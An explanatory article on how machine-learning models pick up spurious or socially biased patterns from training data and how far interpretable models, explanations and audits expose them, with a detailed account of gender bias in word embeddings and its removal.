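# Spurious and harmful patterns learned from data, and how far interpretable models expose them

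## How models learn unwanted patterns, and why readable structure might reveal them

A machine-learning model is a program that makes predictions from patterns in past examples. A hospital might supply thousands of old patient records, each marked with whether the patient survived, and a training procedure turns them into a formula that estimates the next patient's risk. The procedure has no medical knowledge and only searches the records for regularities. Some of those it finds are patterns nobody would have included on purpose, such as a social stereotype, an accident of data collection, or a side effect of the care doctors were already giving. The best-known example is a word embedding (a table that gives each word a list of numbers, learned from the words it appears near) that completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Researchers have since found unwanted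 patterns in medical risk scores, image classifiers and large language models. They disagree about how to catch these patterns before a model is used, and one proposal is to build models whose structure a person can read.

### What training keeps

Most training follows a recipe called empirical risk minimisation, which Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write out in its usual form. There are $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a correct answer $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how wrong a prediction is. From a family of possible models, training picks the model $h$ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

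$$\text{average loss of } h = \frac{\ell(h(x_1), y_1) + \ell(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(h(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Training favors any pattern that lowers the average loss, whether the pattern reflects a cause, a coincidence or a prejudice, because the loss doesn't measure why an input goes with an answer.

Averaging can also hide a model's errors on small groups. A population's expected loss is a weighted sum over groups, $\mathcal{R}(h) = \sum_G \pi_G \mathcal{R}_G(h)$, where $\pi_G$ is a group's share of the population and $\mathcal{R}_G$ is the average loss within it. If patients with a rare condition make up 2% of the records, a model that gets half of them wrong and everyone else right is 99% accurate. As Gourabathina and colleagues point out, the groups that suffer most from this are often ones that nobody labelled or thought of in advance, so nobody calculates their loss separately.

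A toy experiment shows how a network can learn the wrong pattern. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore separate the stars from the moons perfectly, namely shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. A person would go by shape, but the network learned to use position, and its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

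They called this shortcut learning, a name meant to cover problems that researchers had been studying separately as "dataset bias", "covariate shift" or the "Clever Hans effect". Their examples include animals as well as machines. In one, laboratory rats seemed to be telling apart subtly different colours on the walls of a maze, but they were smelling the paint.

The network learns position rather than shape partly because the loss function most often used for classification encourages it to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works. A bigger dataset doesn't necessarily help. Cows mostly stand on grass whether the dataset has a thousand photographs or a million, so grass remains a good predictor of "cow".

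### Why the test score looks fine

Developers usually test a model by splitting one dataset at random, training on most of it and testing on the rest. This detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples. It can't detect a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on the held-out pictures, where the stars are in the same corners. Geirhos and colleagues state that when all the test data come from the same source as the training data, the score cannot distinguish the intended rule from other rules that also fit those data. Doing so requires test data that differ systematically from the training data.

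Fake-news detection is a recent and rather extreme case. Classifiers trained on one popular collection of real and fake articles routinely score above 98%, which is odd, since deciding whether a story is true generally takes evidence from outside the story. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found that all the real articles came from a single news agency, whose name appears in 99.2% of them and in 0.04% of the fake ones. The two sets also have entirely different subject labels, so a classifier given only the subject label got a perfect score. When Verma tested three models trained on the articles on a separate collection of short political claims, they ranked true and false claims barely better than chance (0.54 to 0.57 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5). Short claims aren't much like news articles, so some of the drop may come from the change of format. But performance also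 fell more than expected within the original collection when the topics changed, and the more powerful model, a neural network with a near-perfect test score, lost the most.

A model can get the right answers while doing something pointless along the way. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents that could search the web or run Python code on a mixture of factual questions and mathematics problems. They attached an irrelevant tag, made to look like a web-index label, to the factual questions only. When they then put the same tag on school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, against 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so someone checking only the final answers would have noticed almost nothing. The researchers planted the cue, and the effect appeared only with the tool the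 agent had learned to use well. The experiment does not measure how often such cues arise naturally.

### Three kinds of unwanted pattern

Some of the patterns a model learns are accidents of the data. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious signal as something in the input that predicts the answer but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that produced the data. Its example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand, which can predict the patient's age if one hospital happens to treat more children. Such a pattern fails or misleads once the model is used elsewhere.

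Other patterns are true in the records but dangerous to act on. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients had died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. Records from another hospital with the same practice would presumably show the same pattern, so testing on new data, which can expose a coincidental pattern, would not reveal the danger. The pattern fails only when someone relies on the prediction and withholds the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

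Some patterns are true of society but unjust to act on. If most doctors have been men, the word "doctor" will appear near men's names more often than near women's, and an embedding will learn that association. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* gives the hypothetical example of a careless résumé screener that uses such an embedding to score how "professional" applicants sound, and gives women lower scores because of their first names. The first name is a proxy for sex, meaning a variable that stands in for it. Training on more text from the same society would only strengthen the association.

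A pattern is harmful if acting on it would be dangerous or unjust, whether or not it is true of the data, so a spurious pattern can also be harmful. The distinction is still useful because people need different knowledge to recognize each kind. A radiologist can dismiss a hospital tag on sight. Seeing the problem with the asthma pattern requires knowing how the patients were treated, and with the résumé pattern it requires a judgement about fairness that measurement can't supply.

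People use the word "bias" for all of this, which causes confusion. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates a statistical meaning from a legal one. Statistical bias is systematic distortion, unlike random error, which balances out on average. In US law, discriminatory bias means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex (disparate treatment), or applying a seemingly neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group (disparate impact). Either kind can occur without the other. Bathroom scales that read two kilograms heavy for everybody are statistically biased but don't discriminate. An embedding can accurately record how people write about doctors and still produce an unlawful hiring tool.

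### What "interpretable" means

"Interpretable" is also a loosely used term. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand, but they admit that much of the field assumes you'll know it when you see it. Their account of when interpretability is needed is more useful. A program that sorts post by postcode doesn't need explaining. The need arises when the goal is incomplete, meaning that its specification leaves out something that matters. One of their examples is gendered embeddings, which nobody set out to build and where the pattern "became apparent only after the fact".

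Lipton breaks the idea into three parts. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through the whole calculation from the inputs in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has its own meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree might represent "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, such as whether it can be proved to always reach the same solution. Decomposability seems to matter most for finding a bad pattern, because a doctor can notice that asthma changes the predicted risk in the wrong direction without understanding the entire model at once.

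In practice, "interpretable" refers to certain types of model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, covers decision trees, scoring systems, which add up points assigned to different factors, and generalized additive models, which make predictions by summing a separate curve for each input variable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says that interpretable models share a constraint on their form, chosen to suit the domain, and doubts that a single definition could cover them all.

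A model of one of these types can still be hard to understand, though. Lipton argues that a rule list can be so long, or a linear model have so many inputs, that a compact neural network would be easier to follow. Even a short linear model can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, because people in those groups tend to get vaccinated.

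### Four ways of finding a bad pattern

The most direct way to find unwanted patterns is to read an interpretable model. The investigator examines the rules or curves that produce the predictions, without relying on a second model.

People often use a post hoc explanation for an opaque model, which means applying a separate method after training to explain its predictions. The explanation might be a heat map over an image, or a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't be entirely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original model. It can also match the predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. An imitation that uses race might match most of the model's predictions, but it would wrongly attribute them to race,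 which the original model doesn't use.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods help people catch spurious signals. They trained image models on pictures with a planted tag, stripe or background blur, and kept only the models whose prediction switched more than 85% of the time when they added the signal to a new picture. They also asked 200 people to use explanations to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to use. When participants had no warning about the signal, none of the methods helped them detect it. With a warning, only one did, and only for visible signals. The participants mostly needed a tool that could alert them to signals they didn't already suspect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way of scoring such methods and concludes that some may work on unknown signals.

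Researchers can also inspect a neural network's internal activity. One current technique is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a few active "features" out of many, each meant to stand for one concept. But it is hard to know which concept a feature stands for. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit in the model that becomes active for these people could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing grammatical gender by profession, which looks like bias, but if it represents "male", the model isn't doing this. Only examples that break the link, such as female doctors or men who aren't doctors, can show which concept the unit represents.

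The remaining method is a behavioural audit, which changes a model's inputs and compares the outputs without examining its internals. Yang's comparison of tagged and untagged problems was one such audit. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) audited language models for a tendency to associate sentence structure with subject matter. Asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a model still answered "France", as though someone had asked where Paris is. This example is not typical, since in their controlled tests nonsense questions got the stored answer less than three times in ten, whereas questions with a key word swapped for its opposite got it about nine times in ten. Behavioural audits work even on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect, but someone has to think of which changes to try.

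### The argument for interpretable models

That weakness is where readable models come in, because reading might turn up a pattern that nobody thought to test for. The argument for them has five steps:

1. Training keeps whatever predicts.
2. Accuracy scores do not reveal the fault.
3. Readable structure puts each pattern where a person can see it.
4. Someone who knows the field recognises the pattern as wrong.
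5. That person can remove it without disturbing the rest.

The stars and moons and the fake-news articles are good evidence for steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is more contentious. Rudin holds that possible bias is much easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model, and that such models often need not be less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Readable results let the team fix the data and try again, which improved performance much more and exposed false assumptions about where the data came from. But Rudin's claim about accuracy is chiefly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match neural networks, and those inputs may be hard for anyone to understand.

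Step 4 depends on the reader. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise, which can be incomplete. For example, a recruiter who shares a stereotype is unlikely to object when a model displays it.

In a sum of curves, step 5 means flattening the offending curve and leaving the others alone, but this removes the pattern only if the other variables don't also carry it. Verma used a fully readable model, with one weight for each word or pair of words, and could see exactly which words counted most. Removing the agency's name, the subject labels and the duplicate articles lowered the score only from 0.994 to 0.981 (1 is perfect). Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left it at 0.926. The pattern was the agency's whole house style, spread thinly over the vocabulary, so removing any single piece could not eliminate it.

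Lee and colleagues report that altering one internal feature of a neural network often changes several behaviours at once, and may not reliably change the intended one. Retraining sometimes works better. Yang and colleagues fixed their agent without examining its internals. They had another language model judge each tool call during training, and deducted reward for unnecessary calls. The agent's rate of web searches on the school mathematics problems fell to 0.2%, with or without the tag, and its accuracy rose. However, they had planted the fault themselves, so they knew exactly which decision to penalise.

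## A gender direction in word embeddings

In 2016, researchers found gender stereotypes in word embeddings. The embeddings had learned them from ordinary news articles, through a training method that treats "she" and "he" like any other words. Several kinds of measurement support the finding, but the analogy that made it famous is the weakest evidence because it depends on a rule in the software.

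### Learning words from their neighbours

The embedding came from word2vec, a set of methods from Google researchers. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. One predicts a word from the words around it, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Neither needs hand-labeled text, because the words to be predicted are already in the text.

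Skip-gram gives every word $w$ a vector $v_w$ for when it is the middle word and a vector $u_w$ for when it is a neighbour. The program goes through the text one word at a time. When it reaches "nurse" in "the nurse checked the patient's chart", it treats each nearby word as a correct answer and scores it with the dot product of $v_{\text{nurse}}$ and the nearby word's $u$ vector, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It then adjusts the vectors slightly so that these neighbours score higher.

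If that were all, the program could just raise every score. The real neighbours have to beat other words, but comparing them with a whole vocabulary at every step is slow. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real neighbour $c$, the program draws a few random words $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and trains the vectors to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. It tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

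$$\log \sigma(v_w \cdot u_c) + \log \sigma(-v_w \cdot u_{r_1}) + \dots + \log \sigma(-v_w \cdot u_{r_k})$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The first term grows as the real neighbour's score rises, and the others grow as the random words' scores fall.

Words with similar neighbours therefore end up with similar vectors. "Doctor" and "physician" may rarely appear together, but both appear near "patient" and "hospital", so both need vectors that score well with those words. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The procedure treats gendered neighbours the same way as medical ones, so if "she" and "her" appear near "nurse" more than near "surgeon", that affects the vectors too.

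### Why differences between vectors carry meaning

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares how often words appear near "ice" and near "steam" in a large body of text. The word "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" is only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which is related to both, the ratio is 1.36, and for "fashion", which is related to neither, it is 0.96. A ratio far from 1 therefore indicates a word that distinguishes ice from steam, while a ratio near 1 indicates a word related to both or to neither.

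Subtracting word vectors gives roughly the logarithm of this ratio. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) cites a 2014 result by Levy and Goldberg, who showed that skip-gram with negative sampling pushes the dot product towards a quantity called pointwise mutual information. This measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$v_w \cdot u_c \approx \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

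where $p(c \mid w)$ is the probability of finding $c$ near $w$. If you write this out for "he" and for "she" and subtract, $p(c)$ cancels:

$$(v_{he} - v_{she}) \cdot u_c \approx \log \frac{p(c \mid he)}{p(c \mid she)}$$

Words score positive on the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she" if they appear more often near "he", negative if they appear more often near "she", and close to zero if they appear about equally often near both.

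Analogies work when different word pairs have similar ratios of co-occurrence with context words. Suppose "beard" is about three times as common near "king" as near "queen", and about three times as common near "man" as near "woman". If the two ratios also roughly match for other context words, then king − queen is close to man − woman, so king − man + woman ≈ queen. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, prove that this holds exactly in a simplified model of language. In their model, each word has yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Real text is messier, but their predictions agree well with counts from Wikipedia.

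They also set out to explain an odd earlier observation, that an analogy still works after someone removes from the text every word pair that exemplifies it, such as "man" with "woman" and "king" with "queen". Gender in an embedding evidently comes from the everyday contexts of many words and doesn't depend on sentences that mention the two sexes together. Similarly, the news agency in Verma's fake-news data could be identified from its house style.

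An embedding with 300 numbers per word can't store every ratio exactly, so it compresses them. According to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), the number of dimensions determines how many co-occurrence patterns the vectors retain, and adding dimensions adds finer ones. The vectors presumably retain gender because it affects the contexts of so many words.

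### Measuring the gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a public word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles, which represents each of 3 million words and phrases as a vector of 300 numbers. From the 50,000 most frequent entries, they kept the 26,377 lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 characters, and they scaled every vector to length 1. They note that one might have expected little gender bias because many of the articles' writers were professional journalists. They credit Schmidt with finding the bias independently and writing about it in 2015.

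Simply counting how often each occupation appears beside words for men and women can mislead. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse" because people tend to leave the expected thing unsaid, so a count would make nursing look like a man's job. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of gender bias in 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, also notes that "he went to the doctor" pairs a male word with "doctor" without giving the doctor's sex. An embedding draws on all of a word's contexts, and in the Google News vectors "nurse" is closer to the female words.

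To find a gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs of words:

- she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself
- daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy, female–male

A single pair would be unreliable because words have other uses. "Man" can be an exclamation or a verb, and one can "grandfather" a regulation. So they subtracted the vectors within each of ten pairs and applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than any direction did among ten random vectors. They called it $g$, the gender direction.

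They had also checked the pairs against people's idea of gender. Crowd workers suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". The researchers then guessed each word's gender by whether its vector was closer to "she" or "he", and were right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The embedding had picked up both the fact that waitresses are women and the stereotype that women sew, and closeness to "she" or "he" doesn't distinguish the two.

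Their measure of the overall problem, DirectBias, takes $n$ words that ought to be neutral, $w_1$ to $w_n$, and averages how far each one leans along $g$ in either direction:

$$\text{DirectBias} = \frac{|\cos(w_1, g)|^c + |\cos(w_2, g)|^c + \dots + |\cos(w_n, g)|^c}{n}$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. At $c = 0$, any lean counts in full, and at $c = 1$, a lean counts in proportion to its size. With $c = 1$, the score for 327 occupations was 0.08, which the researchers took as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. That isn't large, though, since a random direction in 300 dimensions would score about 0.05 on average. The score also doesn't show which way each word leans, so it can't show whether the leanings match anyone's stereotypes.

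Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the occupations onto the line between "she" and "he" to measure how far along it each one fell. "Homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" were furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher" were furthest towards "he". Ten crowd workers in the United States judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their judgements and the projections was a moderate 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

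They then repeated the projection on an embedding trained on web pages with GloVe, a method that fits vectors to counts of how often words occur together. The two embeddings ordered the occupations similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so the pattern was not specific to word2vec or to this collection of news.

### Generating analogies

An ordinary analogy question supplies three words and asks for the fourth. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a version that supplies only "she" and "he" and searches for pairs of words $x$ and $y$ that differ in the same direction:

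$$S(x, y) = \begin{cases} \cos(\vec{she} - \vec{he},\; \vec{x} - \vec{y}) & \text{if } \|\vec{x} - \vec{y}\| \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The limit on the distance between $x$ and $y$ keeps the two words related. Without it, the best female counterpart for the vast majority of words would be "her", because it is a very feminine word.

Ten crowd workers judged whether each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least five workers judged 72 of the pairs gender-appropriate, including queen–king and sister–brother, and at least five judged 29 stereotyped. All ten judged midwife–doctor stereotyped, and nine said the same of nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry. Hairdresser–barber counted as both appropriate and stereotyped. About a third of the pairs counted as neither, including practicality–durability and kinda–guy.

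The same paper proposed a way to remove the gender direction from words that should be neutral. It also looked at indirect associations, such as the one between "receptionist" and "softball".

### An association test borrowed from psychology

Around the same time, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) adapted a test from psychology to word embeddings. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than when "insect" does, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly people associate the ideas. The version for embeddings replaces reaction time with the cosine between word vectors.

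Their Word Embedding Association Test uses two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. For example, $X$ might be male names, $Y$ female names, $A$ career words and $B$ family words. The association of one word $w$ is its average similarity to $A$ minus its average similarity to $B$:

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{b})$$

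The effect size is the gap between the two target sets, in units of standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

The largest possible value is 2. To check that a gap isn't due to chance, the test splits the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often a split gives a bigger gap than the real one.

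Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text and on the Google News embedding that Bolukbasi's group used. They took their word lists from published psychology experiments, which left them little room to pick words that would give a dramatic result. The table gives the effect sizes for people and for the two embeddings.

| Targets | Attributes | People | GloVe, web text | word2vec, Google News |
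|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths / arts | Male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
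| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The flower and instrument comparisons are a check, since a preference for flowers over insects is uncontroversial. If the test had failed on those, its results on race and gender would mean little. The numbers in the human column aren't directly comparable with the others, because they measure differences in people's response times, while the embedding figures measure differences between words in a single embedding table.

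The two embedding columns are comparable, and they match closely on gender but less well on names. In the news embedding, the effect for African American names is much smaller and the effect for old people's names disappears. Caliskan and colleagues point out that many of the names are rare in the news text, which makes their vectors noisy, and the age test used only eight names on each side.

They also tested the names from a hiring experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the GloVe embedding, the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two different sets of pleasant and unpleasant words. A program using the embedding to judge applicants would therefore start with a similar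 bias, though this doesn't show that text causes employers to discriminate.

*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes prejudices people state openly with associations they may not be aware of. The distinction matters more to a psychologist who wants to know what the writers thought than to someone deciding whether to use the embedding, since the vectors are the same either way.

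### How closely the vectors follow employment

Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly a word embedding associated 50 occupations with female terms, then compared this with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The correlation was 0.90, although the embedding had been given no employment data. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation was 0.84 between a name's association with female terms and the percentage of people with that name who were women in the 1990 census.

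So the gender pattern largely matches employment records, and collecting better data would not remove it. The match is imperfect, though. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) found that women's share of each occupation explained about half the variation in gender association in the Google News embedding ($r^2 = 0.499$). The paper also examined embeddings trained on American books and other texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990. The average association of occupations moved closer to neutral from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered those jobs. But in every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the words for men. The historical vectors therefore reflected more than the employment figures, perhaps because people wrote more about the men in those jobs.

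### The missing answer

Meanwhile the analogies had become the standard illustration of bias in AI. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out that the software used to complete them excludes the input words from the possible answers. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to", it calculates doctor − man + woman and finds the nearest word other than "man", "woman" or "doctor". It therefore can't return "doctor", however unbiased the embedding is.

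Both of the 2013 word2vec papers mention the rule, as does an appendix to Bolukbasi's paper, which explains that the nearest word is very often the one you started with. The rule makes sense for the puzzles word2vec's developers used as a test, such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to", where the answer is always a new word. When Nissim and colleagues removed the rule, accuracy on those puzzles fell from 0.74 to 0.21. The arithmetic often gave answers like "man is to king as woman is to king", because the vector differences are usually too small to move the result away from its starting point. For analogies about occupations, though, the starting word may well be the right answer.

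They reran the famous examples on the Google News embedding with and without the rule:

| Question | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer_programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer_programmer |

A made-up embedding with four words and four dimensions shows how this happens:

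- man = (0.1, 0, 0.995, 0)
- woman = (−0.1, 0, 0.995, 0)
- doctor = (0.1, 0.995, 0, 0)
- nurse = (−0.2, 0.8, 0, 0.566)

The first number is gender, with positive values for male. The second is medicine, which "doctor" and "nurse" share. The third belongs to "man" and "woman", and the fourth is whatever is particular to nursing. All the vectors have length 1, to within rounding. Now do the arithmetic:

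$$\text{doctor} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (-0.1,\; 0.995,\; 0,\; 0)$$

The cosine of this result with "doctor" is $(-0.1)(0.1) + (0.995)(0.995) = 0.98$. With "nurse" it is $(-0.1)(-0.2) + (0.995)(0.8) = 0.82$, and with "woman" it is only 0.01. "Doctor" is the nearest word, and the software returns "nurse" only because it excludes "doctor" as an answer.

The answer "nurse" isn't evidence that "doctor" leans male. If you make "doctor" perfectly neutral, at (0, 1, 0, 0), the arithmetic still gives "nurse" a cosine of 0.82, the highest of any remaining word once "doctor" is excluded. Reversing the question to "woman is to doctor as man is to" also gives "nurse", because no other medical word is left. A real vocabulary has many medical words, so gender does influence which one ranks next. But you can't tell from the analogy alone how much of the answer is due to gender and how much to excluding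 "doctor".

These toy vectors are still biased. "Doctor" has 0.1 in the gender position and "nurse" has −0.2, and anyone can see this without computing an analogy.

### How choices by the researcher change the answer

The search that produced the 150 pairs has a similar limitation. It can't return "she is to doctor as he is to doctor", because a word minus itself is zero, which has no direction. Its results also depend on the settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to", Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and "gynecologist" with 100,000. Tightening the distance limit from 1 to 0.8 with one of the smaller vocabularies gave "doctors", which few people would call biased. The example in Bolukbasi's title came from the ordinary arithmetic rather than this search. The search started from 50,000 entries, which didn't include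 "computer programmer" because the phrase ranks 57,255th by frequency.

An answer can also be ambiguous because the question doesn't specify which relationship is meant. "Gynecologist" could reflect a belief about which doctors are women, or the fact that the patients are women.

Nissim and colleagues' most worrying example is a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues, whose first version reported that "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The researchers had accidentally entered the question backwards, so the embedding had produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", the reverse of the stereotype they reported. They had looked down the list of top answers until they found one that fitted. They corrected the mistake in later versions, but a striking analogy is poor evidence on its own if a backwards question can still yield the expected prejudice.

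These objections apply only to measurements that use analogies. Projecting "nurse" onto the line between "she" and "he" doesn't involve searching for the nearest word, so the software has no words to exclude. The same is true of the association test and the comparisons with employment. Nissim and colleagues object to analogies as a way of detecting bias, but they say that embeddings encode human biases and cite Caliskan's and Garg's results among their evidence.

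Later work found similar evidence in other kinds of text. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) found gender stereotypes consistently in embeddings of more than 65 million words from children's and adults' conversations, books, films and television. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied the association test to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75. The strength of the stereotypes varied with the society, as one would expect if they come from what people write.

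### What made the pattern visible

An embedding isn't an interpretable model in the usual sense, because none of the 300 coordinates for each word means anything on its own. Korchinski and colleagues show why in their derivation, where the vectors can use any set of perpendicular axes. Rotating the whole embedding would change every number in it but leave every dot product and cosine the same, so nothing in training favors putting gender in any single coordinate. Someone reading the coordinates for "receptionist" therefore wouldn't see its association with gender.

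The discovery was possible because the vectors were public and the relationships between them are simple. The same subtraction means roughly the same thing in different parts of the vocabulary, so ten familiar word pairs were enough to find a direction, and a projection was enough to place any word along it. A 2016 draft from Caliskan's group, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, similarly argues that a system open to inspection can at least make such errors explicit, so that people can monitor and correct them. The draft also warns that openness can't be sufficient, because the prejudice comes from the culture and nobody can identify it without knowing the society.

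Bolukbasi and colleagues were looking for gender, so they chose pairs like "she" and "he". When they tried the direction between "minorities" and "whites" in the same embedding, "butler" and "footballer" came out at one end and "parliamentarian" and "lawyer" at the other. That pattern was already in the vectors, but the researchers had to choose different words to find it. In this respect the work was closer to a behavioural audit than to reading a rule list, since someone had to decide what to test.

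*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents an algorithm that generates association tests automatically, to reduce this dependence. Given three public embeddings and a list of names from the US Social Security Administration, it produced tests that captured racial, gender, religious and age biases, and crowd workers confirmed that these biases largely matched human stereotypes. The paper gives caste as an example of a bias the usual approach could miss, because an expert in the United States might never think to test an embedding's associations with certain Indian surnames.

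## Removing the gender direction, and what remained

Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction and tried deleting it. Their method reduces the gender component of words like "nurse" to zero and barely affects the embedding's scores on standard tests. But most of the pattern remained in how the words relate to one another. Later methods that remove much more of the pattern have usually still left some of it.

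### Neutralize and equalize

The method, called hard debiasing, has to treat "nurse" and "grandmother" differently, because only "grandmother" is gendered by definition. The researchers started with 218 words with gendered dictionary definitions and trained a classifier on them to find others, for a total of 6,449 gender-specific words out of 3 million. They counted every other word as neutral.

The *neutralize* step removes the gender component from each neutral word:

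$$\vec{w}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot g)\,g}{\|\vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot g)\,g\|}$$

The dot product $\vec{w} \cdot g$ is the word vector's component along the gender direction $g$. The numerator is the vector with that component removed, and dividing by the numerator's length restores the vector's length to 1.

The *equalize* step applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It averages the two vectors and removes the average's gender component, which leaves a vector $\nu$ for whatever the words have in common. Then it puts the words on either side of $\nu$, at equal distances along $g$ (which here points towards the female words):

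$$\text{grandmother}_{\text{new}} = \nu + \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\; g \qquad \text{grandfather}_{\text{new}} = \nu - \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\; g$$

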